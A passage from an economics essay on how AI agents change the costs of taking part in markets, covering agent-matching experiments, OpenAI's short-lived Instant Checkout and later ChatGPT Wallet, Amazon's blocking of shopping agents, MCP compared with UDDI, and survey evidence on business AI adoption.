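The flood of requests was much worse in the Strange Loop Canon simulation. When every customer had an agent that could message service providers, requests rose fivefold, the share that got a reply fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. Providers sent only about 10 replies for every 48 they had sent before. Providers with a fixed capacity would have sent as many replies as before, so the size of the drop probably depends on the cost the simulation assigned to handling each message. Real providers might filter requests better, or they might stop reading them.

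Prices recovered most of the lost welfare in the simulation, because customers could show how much they wanted a match. Shahidi and colleagues expect real platforms to charge too, for instance for each post on social media. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, already lets their owners charge agents for visits. Such fees deliberately restore some of the barrier to taking part that agents removed, which makes sense on a crowded platform but would make a new one with too few users harder to start.

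### Agents that match with one another

Agents that know what their owners want still have to agree on who gets what. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, set up small markets with five AI agents on each side, such as jobseekers and companies, and ran each setup 100 times. In some markets, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, and in others, one side submitted rankings to a central procedure.

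Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every setup. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the share never exceeded 60%. Letting agents choose whom to approach helped, with stable matches in 99% or 100% of trials in three setups, but the share was usually below 70%. Agents reported their preferences honestly nearly all the time under deferred acceptance, and more often than people in comparable experiments.

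The experiment by Hoshino and colleagues suggests that central matching could work well once people delegate to agents. But the researchers gave the agents their preferences, and every agent had access to everyone else's, so the experiment did not test whether agents could find out what real people want. Central matching also needs all ten participants to use the same procedure. Agents make it easier to follow the rules of a central market, but somebody still has to set up the market and get both sides to join.

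Outside the laboratory, some people will give their agents clearer instructions than others. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that bought or sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated directly, and they depended on who had written the instructions. Some of the effort people once spent learning to use software may therefore go into learning to instruct agents.

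A market could require less than a full ranking of products. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, suggests that an agent can easily report how much its owner cares about a few features, such as price, battery life and sound quality. For six features, the agent reports six numbers, however many products there are. This method assumes that a product's value is the sum of the values of its features, so it can't represent the preferences of someone who cares about battery life only if the device is light enough to carry.

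Better information cannot increase the supply of products that everyone wants. In one of Aldridge's examples, three shoppers each want one of three products, and all rank them in the same order. Each of the six ways to share out the products leaves at least one shopper worse off than they would be, on average, with a random draw.

### Background networking

Agents might also find partners that nobody was looking for. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this "background networking". A person would give an agent access to their social media posts, search profiles and chatbot histories. The agent would use these to build a private profile of what the person wants and can offer, and might interview them about whatever was least clear. It would then search a registry of other people's wants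 and offers, which would reveal only enough about each person to show whether a connection was worth exploring.

Forethought judges that current AI systems already bring such tools within reach. It expects people to adopt them, because they would pay to find opportunities they would otherwise miss, much as they pay brokers. It is less sure how soon this will happen. It acknowledges that the service would be worth less while it had few users, and suggests starting with a single community, as Facebook did with one university at a time. For groups that do not exist yet, it points to dominant assurance contracts, which give people a reason to sign up early because the organiser pays them if too few others join. Forethought has no trial of such a network to support these judgements.

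Its authors consider privacy the hard problem. A registry that is too open would help governments, companies or stalkers spy on people, and one that is too closed would help criminals and cartels find one another. They suggest restricting who can see which data, but they are not sure how best to balance these risks.

### Disclosure and control

An agent saves its owner the most work when it can see the most data. A workshop owner who lets an agent read his order book and emails never has to type in how many sheets he needs or correct the number when a customer cancels. But he also has to disclose more information. Shahidi and colleagues note that a company could guess that a woman was pregnant from her late-night browsing and vitamin purchases, then offer her a lower salary.

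Agents can also let people reveal less to one another. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave in case the question counts against her. Shahidi and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance to let their agents ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers. Asking about leave would then reveal nothing about her, because every applicant's agent would ask.

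This does not help with price, because both sides have a reason to conceal what they would accept. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no system for trade between one buyer and one seller can always be honest, voluntary, efficient and free of outside subsidy when neither knows the other's limit and a deal might not be worthwhile. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the two sides submit sealed bids and split the difference. In the standard solution, they reach a deal only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. About 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides fail, but these are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gain. AI agents would have the same reasons to bluff even if they knew their owners' limits perfectly. Forethought, which proposes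 neutral AI mediators for negotiations, accepts that misleading the mediator will sometimes benefit a party and hopes to make that rare.

The costs that agents leave untouched strongly affect whether a network can start. In the earlier model, the thousand firms had costs spread evenly from 20 to 100, and the network needed 286 members to grow. Suppose 15 units of each firm's cost come from disclosure, and AI removes 90% of the rest. The average cost falls by about two-thirds, from 60 to 19.5, and critical mass falls to 109 firms. If AI had instead reduced every part of the cost by the same two-thirds, 52 firms would have been enough. The first firms to join have little work to do, so disclosure was already most of their cost, and saving work helps them least.

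Control is a similar problem. An agent that can make commitments for its owner could cause the trouble that one-click meeting invitations caused the executive secretary at Boeing, and far more often. Shahidi and colleagues say agents must learn when to act alone and when to consult their owners, and frequent consultation uses up some of the time that delegation saves. They also distinguish an agent that people bring to a platform from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends them. The platform's agent is easier to use and better connected, but it may steer people towards whatever benefits the platform.

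Integration is becoming cheaper for companies that want to connect. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents one standard way to use outside tools. Aldridge notes that each agent and each tool then needs only one connection, a saving like the one hospitals get from a common record format. But companies can still keep their systems closed. Rothschild argues that agents could bring the cost of communication between companies close to zero, and that the large platforms have a reason to prevent this, because customers are more likely to stay if it is hard to deal with anyone else.

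## Buying through chatbots: when the other side must agree

Even if an AI agent takes over almost all the work of dealing with another business, that business can still refuse to deal with the agent. In the plywood purchase, an agent could write to twenty mills in a second, but a mill that keeps its best prices for long-standing customers could ignore the message. Cheaper software helps a mill that would like to quote but finds the paperwork tedious, but it doesn't help with one that dislikes the terms.

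Online shopping shows the difference well because much of the structured input that agents need already exists. Shops list their goods and prices on websites and take card payments.

### Instant Checkout

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States, which let people buy from Etsy's American sellers without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other companies, were "coming soon" (*Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025). There was almost no cold-start problem on the buyers' side, because more than 700 million people used ChatGPT every week.

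When a user asked for, say, running shoes under $100, ChatGPT showed products from across the web. If a product's merchant had joined the system, a "Buy" button appeared, and the user confirmed the order, address and payment. Stripe, the payment company that developed the system with OpenAI, then issued a token that stood in for the buyer's card and worked only for that merchant and that total. ChatGPT passed the order and the token to the merchant's own system. The merchant could decline the order. If it accepted, it charged the card, worked out the sales tax, shipped the goods and handled any returns.

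OpenAI and Stripe published the rules for these messages as the Agentic Commerce Protocol. According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in US*, a merchant had to implement a product feed, a connection through which ChatGPT could open and complete an order, and a way to accept the token. OpenAI advertised that a merchant already using Stripe could enable payments with "as little as one line of code", but someone still had to supply the feed and connect the order system. The merchant also paid a small fee on each sale.

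OpenAI also gave merchants a mild reason to fear staying out of Instant Checkout. It said that its product results did not favour items with the feature. But when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them on factors that included price, quality, availability and whether they had enabled Instant Checkout.

Etsy's sellers were available at once because Etsy had joined on their behalf, while Shopify's arrived slowly. On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot combined, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Other reports put the number live in ChatGPT alone at about thirty, which the research firm Forrester called "a drop in the bucket" in *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce”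 Just Pulled Back*. Even thirty out of a million merchants is only 3 in 100,000.

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. A spokesperson told The Information that the feature was moving to apps, small programs that retailers build to run inside ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Moves Commerce Focus to Brand-Owned ChatGPT Apps* reports that OpenAI explained the move as a way to give merchants greater control.

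### Why it ended

Slow onboarding explains the small number of merchants fairly well. Connecting a shop takes more than adding a payment button. Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on "Buy in ChatGPT"* relays The Information's report that OpenAI stopped after discovering how much else online shopping involves. Forrester points out that Instant Checkout had no stock information. Without it, a shop can sell its last coat twice, then has to cancel one order and refund an annoyed customer. The contrast between Etsy and Shopify also fits this explanation, because the sellers who joined quickly were those whose platform had done the work for them.

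Merchants may also have wanted to keep direct contact with their customers. Under the protocol they remained the legal seller and handled everything after the sale, but they lost the customer's visit before it, when a shop can suggest a matching belt, offer a loyalty scheme or see what the customer looked at but didn't buy. Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI products, called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time", according to Retail Insight Network. He wanted customers to get Walmart's own personalised experience wherever they started shopping. OpenAI's statements about merchant control are consistent with this, but a company closing a product has reason to say that its partners wanted something better rather than admit that users weren't interested.

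The Information's source said that users were researching products in the chatbot without buying them there. The best evidence on this comes from Walmart. According to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), Danker told WIRED that the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) for purchases completed inside ChatGPT was one-third of the rate when ChatGPT sent people to Walmart's website. At that ratio, if 30 of every 1,000 people sent to the website bought something, only 10 of every 1,000 offered checkout inside ChatGPT would. Walmart had already agreed to take part and connected its systems, so a lack of consent or integration can't explain the gap.

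As far as Danker's account shows, Walmart did not assign shoppers at random, and people who click through to a shop may be keener to buy. The feature's design may also matter, since OpenAI launched it for single items only, which suits buying a handmade bowl better than a week's groceries. Still, the comparison is more informative than the merchant count because it approximates a situation where merchants have already joined.

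The causes also reinforced one another. With so few merchants, most people who asked ChatGPT about shoes never saw a "Buy" button, and merchants who heard that few people were buying had little reason to hurry to join. But adding many more merchants would probably not have saved the feature if shoppers had behaved as they did with Walmart. Onboarding seems to be the main reason so few merchants were live, while OpenAI seems to have given up so soon mainly because of how shoppers behaved.

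People are sometimes willing to buy through a chatbot. Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, compares products and can buy an item automatically when it reaches a price the customer has set. Forrester reports that in late 2025 Amazon credited Rufus with an estimated $10 billion increase in annualised sales, though some of those customers would have bought anyway and Amazon had an interest in reporting a large figure. But Rufus is single-party automation. It works inside Amazon's own shop, where the customer's card and address are already on file and no other business has to agree.

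Forrester suggested that a change of partner was another cause. Five days before dropping Instant Checkout, OpenAI had announced a partnership with Amazon that included a $50 billion investment, and Forrester thought the feature might return as an Amazon "Buy" button. In November, Amazon was still blocking outside agents from buying on its site, which makes this explanation much weaker.

### Handing the checkout back to the shop

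In the version that replaced Instant Checkout, people compare products in ChatGPT and then pay at the retailer's own checkout. Seven large retailers, including Target, Best Buy and The Home Depot, were soon supplying their products through the protocol, according to The Keyword. Shopify said that its merchants could now join automatically through its catalogue, with no setup. Joining took almost no effort, but merchants also no longer had to give up the checkout, so it is impossible to tell from this change whether the effort or the loss of the checkout had been holding them back.

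Apps gave retailers more control than the catalogue did, but retailers had to build them. By the end of March, ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations from all kinds of companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) found that the apps were hard to find and that hesitant partners had limited what the apps could do. A company could build an app and still withhold most of its service from it.

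In January 2026, Google had announced a rival standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with Shopify, Etsy, Walmart, Target and Wayfair. It lets people pay inside Google's AI search and Gemini while the retailer remains the seller. Google started with an advantage because many shops had been sending it product feeds for years to appear in its shopping results. But this advantage had not yet brought in many merchants by March, when the dozen on Shopify included those selling through Gemini.

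Shops also have less reason to adopt either standard because there are two. Stripe had presented the protocol it built with OpenAI as the only connection a shop would need to sell through AI agents. A shop that wants to sell through both ChatGPT and Gemini now has to support two protocols or rely on a company like Shopify to do it.

Merchants were more willing to pay for customers than to hand over the checkout. In September, Shopify became the first e-commerce company to connect its merchants to ChatGPT's advertising, letting them sync their shops and advertise directly in the chat (Nichols, 2026, *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration*). Forrester had written in March that the partnership between Shopify and OpenAI appeared to be over.

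OpenAI returned to purchases on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which works with the company's personal AI agents, called dots. Users add a card once, then check the items and total before each purchase and approve it with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, which the agent uses to pay. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes no cut for now and expects that people will eventually set spending limits and let the agent buy without asking each time.

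Merchants have to do far less to support the wallet than they did for Instant Checkout. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as a payment method that businesses can accept with their existing systems, as long as their websites don't block the agent and their fraud checks don't reject it.

| Route | What the seller has to do | Where the buyer pays | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
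| Instant Checkout | Supply a feed, connect its order system, accept the token | In the chat | Ended in March |
| Product listings | Supply a feed, or let Shopify do it | On the seller's site | Seven large retailers soon after the change |
| Apps in ChatGPT | Build and maintain an app | Depends on the app | Over 300 apps of all kinds by the end of March |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Let the agent in | On the seller's site, with a token | US Pro subscribers only, from November |

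Some sites stop agents by accident because their security software treats any automated visitor as an attack. OpenAI has published a guide to help these sites, and is working with fraud-detection firms and payment providers. Fixing this is a matter of effort, and the problem should shrink as software improves. Other companies block agents on purpose, and a guide to configuring firewalls will not persuade them to stop. The wallet was three weeks old at the start of December and available only to Pro subscribers, so it is too early to judge how people will take to it.

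### When the seller refuses

Amazon has refused most openly. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click next. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label its assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

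Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled it on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court held that the person using the browser, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers through the agent. The judges also thought an injunction would restrict the development of a new technology, but they limited the ruling to the facts of the case, according to Retail Insight Network.

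MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the same court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law, specifically the conditions of use that Amazon's customers accept. The August ruling makes it harder to treat an unwelcome agent as a hacker, but it doesn't require Amazon to give it access.

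Amazon had just begun to block another agent, Meta's Muse. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon said it did so because Muse did not identify itself, seemed to capture and store customers' login details, and skipped the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords. Amazon's spokesperson said that applications which buy from other businesses should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

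Security is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't seem to fully explain why Amazon blocks shopping agents. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Meta's, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), although ChatGPT Wallet was designed so that the agent never sees the card. Bishop's *Amazon's fight with Meta* (2026) frames the dispute as being about who owns the customer relationship when an agent does the buying.

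A simple calculation shows why one shop might welcome agents and another refuse them. Suppose a shop earns $4 on an order, and another $1.50 from advertising and impulse purchases when the customer browses in person. An agent service charges the shop $1 an order. An order that the shop would not otherwise have got is worth $3. An order that merely moves from the website to the agent is also worth $3, but it replaces one worth $5.50, so the shop loses $2.50. If n is the share of the agent's orders that the shop would not otherwise have got, accepting agents pays when

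3n > 2.5(1 − n)

which means n must be above about 45%. If the service charges nothing, as OpenAI does for now, the condition becomes 4n > 1.5(1 − n), and n need only be above 27%.

The calculation leaves out the work of connecting to the agent. For a little-known potter on Etsy, nearly every order from an agent is new. But Forrester's February 2026 survey found that 54% of American adults who use the internet had searched for products on Amazon in the past month, so many of an agent's orders would have reached Amazon anyway.

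The share n also depends on what competitors do. If a shopper's agent can't buy from one shop but can buy from its rival, the first shop loses an order it used to get. Refusing agents costs a shop little while most of its rivals also refuse, but more as they start to accept. Consent can therefore have a critical mass of its own, even when joining takes no work.

Airlines may be near the start of this process. In the week of the wallet's launch, United announced that it would restrict agents on its site, including those that come through travel agencies and price-comparison services (Steele 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Constantin reports that the broker Schwab and the bank JPMorgan block agents. The calculation fits financial firms less well, because they probably stand to lose much more from a mistaken or hijacked agent than they earn from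 browsing.

Other platforms have chosen to join. When OpenAI introduced dots in Germany, its launch partners included the price-comparison site Check24, the classified-ads site Kleinanzeigen, the online grocer Knuspr and MyHammer, a site for finding tradespeople. iBusiness' *OpenAI nutzt vier deutsche Digitalplattformen für KI-Helfer dots* (2026) says the assistant can research offers, fill a shopping basket and find tradespeople. Tradespeople need customers' enquiries more than their attention to a web page, so MyHammer has less to lose from an agent than Amazon does. Launch partners may also have had a say in the terms, unlike a shop that simply finds an agent on its site.

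### Two ways to let software find services

Programmers have tried before to let one company's software find and use another's. In September 2000, Microsoft, IBM and the business-software company Ariba announced UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), a kind of telephone directory for software. A company would enter its name and contacts, its line of business, and the technical details other programs needed to connect to its services. Another company's program could then search the directory, find a supplier and start placing orders.

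IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public copies of the directory and closed them in January 2006. They said the registries had served their purpose as a test, and pointed to more than 50,000 entries. But few businesses had come to depend on them, and closing them caused little disruption.

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024, has some of the same aims. A developer writes a small program called a server that connects a tool, such as a database or a calendar, to an AI system. The server gives the system a list of the tool's functions, with a written description of each. The model reads the list, picks a function and sends a request in a standard form, and the server returns the result. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, although it came from a competitor, and Google said the following month that it would support it too. By December 2025, Anthropic counted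 more than 10,000 active public servers.

Much of the difference between UDDI and MCP is that MCP's first user could benefit alone. A company that registered in an empty UDDI directory gained nothing until others joined, the same problem a new marketplace has. With MCP, a programmer could connect her own assistant to her own database. If writing the server took two hours and saved her ten minutes a day, she recovered that time after 12 working days, even if no one else ever used the protocol. MCP could therefore spread without first reaching a critical mass.

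Anthropic and its partners also left the directory until last, opening an official registry of MCP servers in September 2025, when there were already thousands to list. UDDI had opened its directory before there were many services to put in it.

UDDI's history inside companies supports this explanation. Microsoft built the same kind of directory into Windows Server 2003 so that a firm could list its services for its own programmers, and a single management could both fill the directory and benefit from it. But the technology of the two periods also differed. A program in 2002 could find a service in the directory and still need a programmer to work out what its functions meant, while a language model can read a description and try the function. MCP might have struggled in 2002 even with useful first connections, and language models might have made a public UDDI directory useful.

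Buyers and suppliers may not have wanted UDDI for its main purpose either. Companies rarely choose a supplier by having a program search a list of firms they don't know, for the same reasons they stayed out of the online exchanges of those years.

MCP spread first where consent was easy to get because the programmer owned the database or already had an account with the service. The protocol does not require a company to offer a server or to answer every agent that calls. Amazon could offer a server for its shop and still decide which agents may place orders.

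## What adoption studies show

Few companies announce that they are turning AI agents away, as Amazon did, so researchers who study the wider economy rely on surveys and payment records. Their estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, depending largely on whom they count and what they count as use.

### Why the rates differ

The US Census Bureau produces some of the lowest figures. Every two weeks it asks part of a sample of 1.2 million employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 the question was about AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau then changed it to AI "in any of its business functions". An accountancy firm that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so the results from before and after the change do not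 form a single trend. The rate rose from about 10% to about 18% with the change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because of an executive order, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and noting that the term was formerly AI. The new wording seems to have made little difference to the results. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Census figures, gives 24.6% for the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two.

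The Census rate also counts a two-person café and a bank with 50,000 staff as one firm each. Allen (2026) reports in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms account for only 26.6% of employment. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees account for 56.2%. If 20% of small firms, 30% of medium-sized firms and 60% of large firms used AI, then 21% of firms would use it, but 44% of employees would work at a firm that did.

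Allen thinks that differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are probably the main reason survey estimates of AI use vary so much. Later Census results suggest that weighting by employment explains less of the gap than one might expect. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated from a November 2025 survey of executives that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that use AI. For nearly the same period, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found a rate of 32% when they weighted the Census answers by employment and 18% when they counted every firm equally. Weighting therefore closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. For the rest, Allen suggests that firms may read the Census question as asking about substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report that their company uses AI.

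Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that 45% of American workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 41% the previous November. They consider this a lower bound, because people may not notice AI features inside other software. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 employees and found that just over 27% used AI frequently in early 2026.

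Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, checks whether its customers paid for an AI product in a given month. In October 2026, 56.8% did (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Ramp had argued in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the old Census question missed a great deal of use. But payment data leave out free tools and AI features built into other products, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. A firm can also pay for a subscription that its staff hardly use, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses.

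The highest adoption figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

| Source of the figure | Whom it counts | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
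| Gallup panel | US employees | Frequent use at work | Over 27%, early 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job | 45%, May 2026 |
| Ramp | US businesses that use Ramp | Paying for an AI product that month | 56.8%, October 2026 |
| Atlanta Fed | US firms, weighted by employment | Any AI use | 78%, November 2025 |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Their organisation's regular use in at least one function | Nearly nine in ten, May–June 2026 |

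### How firms use it

The Census Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those it asked. Of the 18% of firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Bonney and colleagues list distribution, production and sourcing among the least common.

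Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so some workers evidently use it before their firm formally adopts it. Some firms also formally adopt AI before their workers use it. Among firms where workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. Tabarrok adds that 13% reported coding. Most firms (65%) reported three tasks or fewer.

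According to Tabarrok, 64% of firms that had adopted AI had changed nothing about the business to use it, 15% had trained existing staff and another 15% had built new workflows. AI had taken over employees' tasks at about a tenth of adopters. Among these, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks had risen from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Adopters are about a fifth of all firms, so that 7.1% is still only about one firm in 700.

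The overall rate has risen by about a third since those answers were given, but spending remains very uneven. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee a month, compared with a median of $10,200 among the top 1%. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

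Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for agents that work without supervision. Such agents should keep working at weekends, and if they worked evenly through the week, about 14% of their activity would fall on Sunday. Sunday's share of the text that businesses processed with AI fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. That is probably right for coding, but an agent that answers suppliers' emails would also do little on Sundays, when suppliers send few emails.

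### What executives have noticed

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks to get a good response, and reasoned that executives know their own firms better than outside forecasters do. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, most commonly to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours.

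More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, which the researchers defined as sales per employee. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. Employees in the United States expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

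The 1.4% productivity gain that executives forecast over three years is just under half a percentage point a year. Yotzov and colleagues call that sizeable after a long period of weak productivity growth, but it is well short of the explosive growth that some economists discuss. The forecast may be wrong, since the executives based it on experience with much weaker models than those of late 2026.

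Later studies have found more effects. According to the trade publication TechInformed, an Atlanta Fed paper from March 2026 found productivity gains that varied by sector. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in their organisation's operating profit. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, linked Ramp's payments to workforce records for more than 21,000 firms and found that those that adopted AI increased employment by 10%. This contrasts with the executives' forecast of job cuts, and may be partly because firms that are already growing are more likely to buy new tools.

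### Faster than electric motors

The economic historian Paul David argued in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that small early gains are normal for a technology that requires firms to reorganise. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

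To compare AI with motors, researchers need to measure how much work AI does, because a survey like the Census Bureau's would have counted a factory with a single motor as an adopter. Hours of use are the closest available equivalent. In January and February 2026, 43% of American workers used AI on the job, but they spent only 5.2% of all US work hours using it, according to St. Louis Fed figures reported by TechInformed. By this rough comparison, AI reached a level a little over three years after the launch of ChatGPT that motors had not reached after nearly twenty. Hours are an imperfect substitute for power, though, since someone can spend an hour with a chatbot and gain nothing.

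In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 15 technologies reached 166 countries over two centuries and found that they arrived 45 years after invention on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Makridis notes that generative AI matched or outpaced personal computers and the internet in its first two years. The size of its lead depends partly on the starting date, since counting from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, adds five years to AI's age.

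New businesses adopt AI especially quickly. JPMorganChase found that 10% of the small businesses founded in 2025 were paying for AI within six months, far sooner than older firms reached that level. A new firm has no old routines to replace, just as the owner of a new factory could design it around electric motors from the start.

Factory electrification took about forty years to reach the halfway point, although owners did not need one another's agreement to adopt it. A long delay between a technology's arrival and its large effects therefore doesn't show that the technology depended on many parties joining.

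### Why firms and workers hold back

The clearest evidence on why firms don't use AI is a few years old. Census researchers found that the most common reason firms gave in surveys from September 2023 to February 2024 was that AI did not apply to their business. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found in its 2023 survey of management practices that firms most often named difficulty finding a use for AI, ahead of cost and a lack of skills.

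Survey respondents may answer "not applicable" for different reasons. A window cleaner may be right that a chatbot has little to offer, or may not have heard of a scheduling tool that would help. The owner of one of the eight furniture workshops might give the same answer because nobody has set up a system for buying plywood jointly, so the survey can't record a refusal to join one.

Bick and colleagues looked for jobs where workers use AI less than its abilities would suggest. They predicted each occupation's adoption from a published score of how much of its work AI could speed up, then compared the prediction with actual use. Among receptionists, 7.6% used AI, against a prediction of 54.0%. Among medical secretaries, 16.8% used it, against a prediction of 61.0%. Chief executives used AI more than predicted, at 79.7% against 52.4%.

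The researchers suggest that clerical workers may have fewer of the necessary skills or less reason to use AI, and that standard procedures, compliance rules and confidential data may make it harder for them to do so. People with more freedom in how they work, such as chief executives, can try it for themselves. These explanations are the researchers' own, since they did not ask non-users for their reasons.

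Adoption studies provide better evidence on learning. The task accounts for only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises that to 44%, so some people use AI across most of their work while colleagues with the same duties hardly use it. Users with at least six months' experience used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, or 9% of the 4.7 tasks that an average worker performs. Early adopters may be keener, but a second test, which used the adoption rates of other people doing the same tasks, also suggested that experience with AI in one task carries over to others.

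AI use is also linked to management. In Makridis's data, employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *More than just plug and play* that British firms with better management practices in 2020 were more likely to have adopted AI by 2023. The same practices did not predict the adoption of robots or specialised software, which makes it less likely that well-run firms simply buy more technology of every kind. A firm can improve its management or train its staff without waiting for anyone else.

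#### Missing context

A model can also be capable of a task but lack the information to do it. Only 10.7% of workers who estimate project costs use AI for that task, against a predicted 27.8%. Bick and colleagues name access to organisational data as one possible obstacle.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 analysed how businesses used its Claude models through their own software. Businesses supplied much longer inputs for complex tasks, but output length rose much less than proportionally. Anthropic concluded that gathering the right context could be a bottleneck for some firms, which might first need to do costly work on their data. The evidence comes from tasks that businesses had managed to hand to a model, so it is weaker for the tasks they gave up on.

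As with the choir treasurer's records and the workshops' order books, missing context is a participation problem only when somebody else holds it.

### What the figures can show about participation costs

The theory predicts that single-party uses will spread first, and survey results fit this prediction. Writing, searching, analysing documents and coding need nobody else's consent. But chatbots are also strongest at these tasks, so the same pattern would appear even if participation costs did not matter.

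AI use by business function doesn't settle the question either. Sourcing and distribution involve other companies and are among the least common uses, as the theory would suggest. But production is also a rare use, even though a firm can automate its own production alone. Sales and marketing is the most common use despite involving outsiders, because a firm can write an advertisement without asking the people who will read it.

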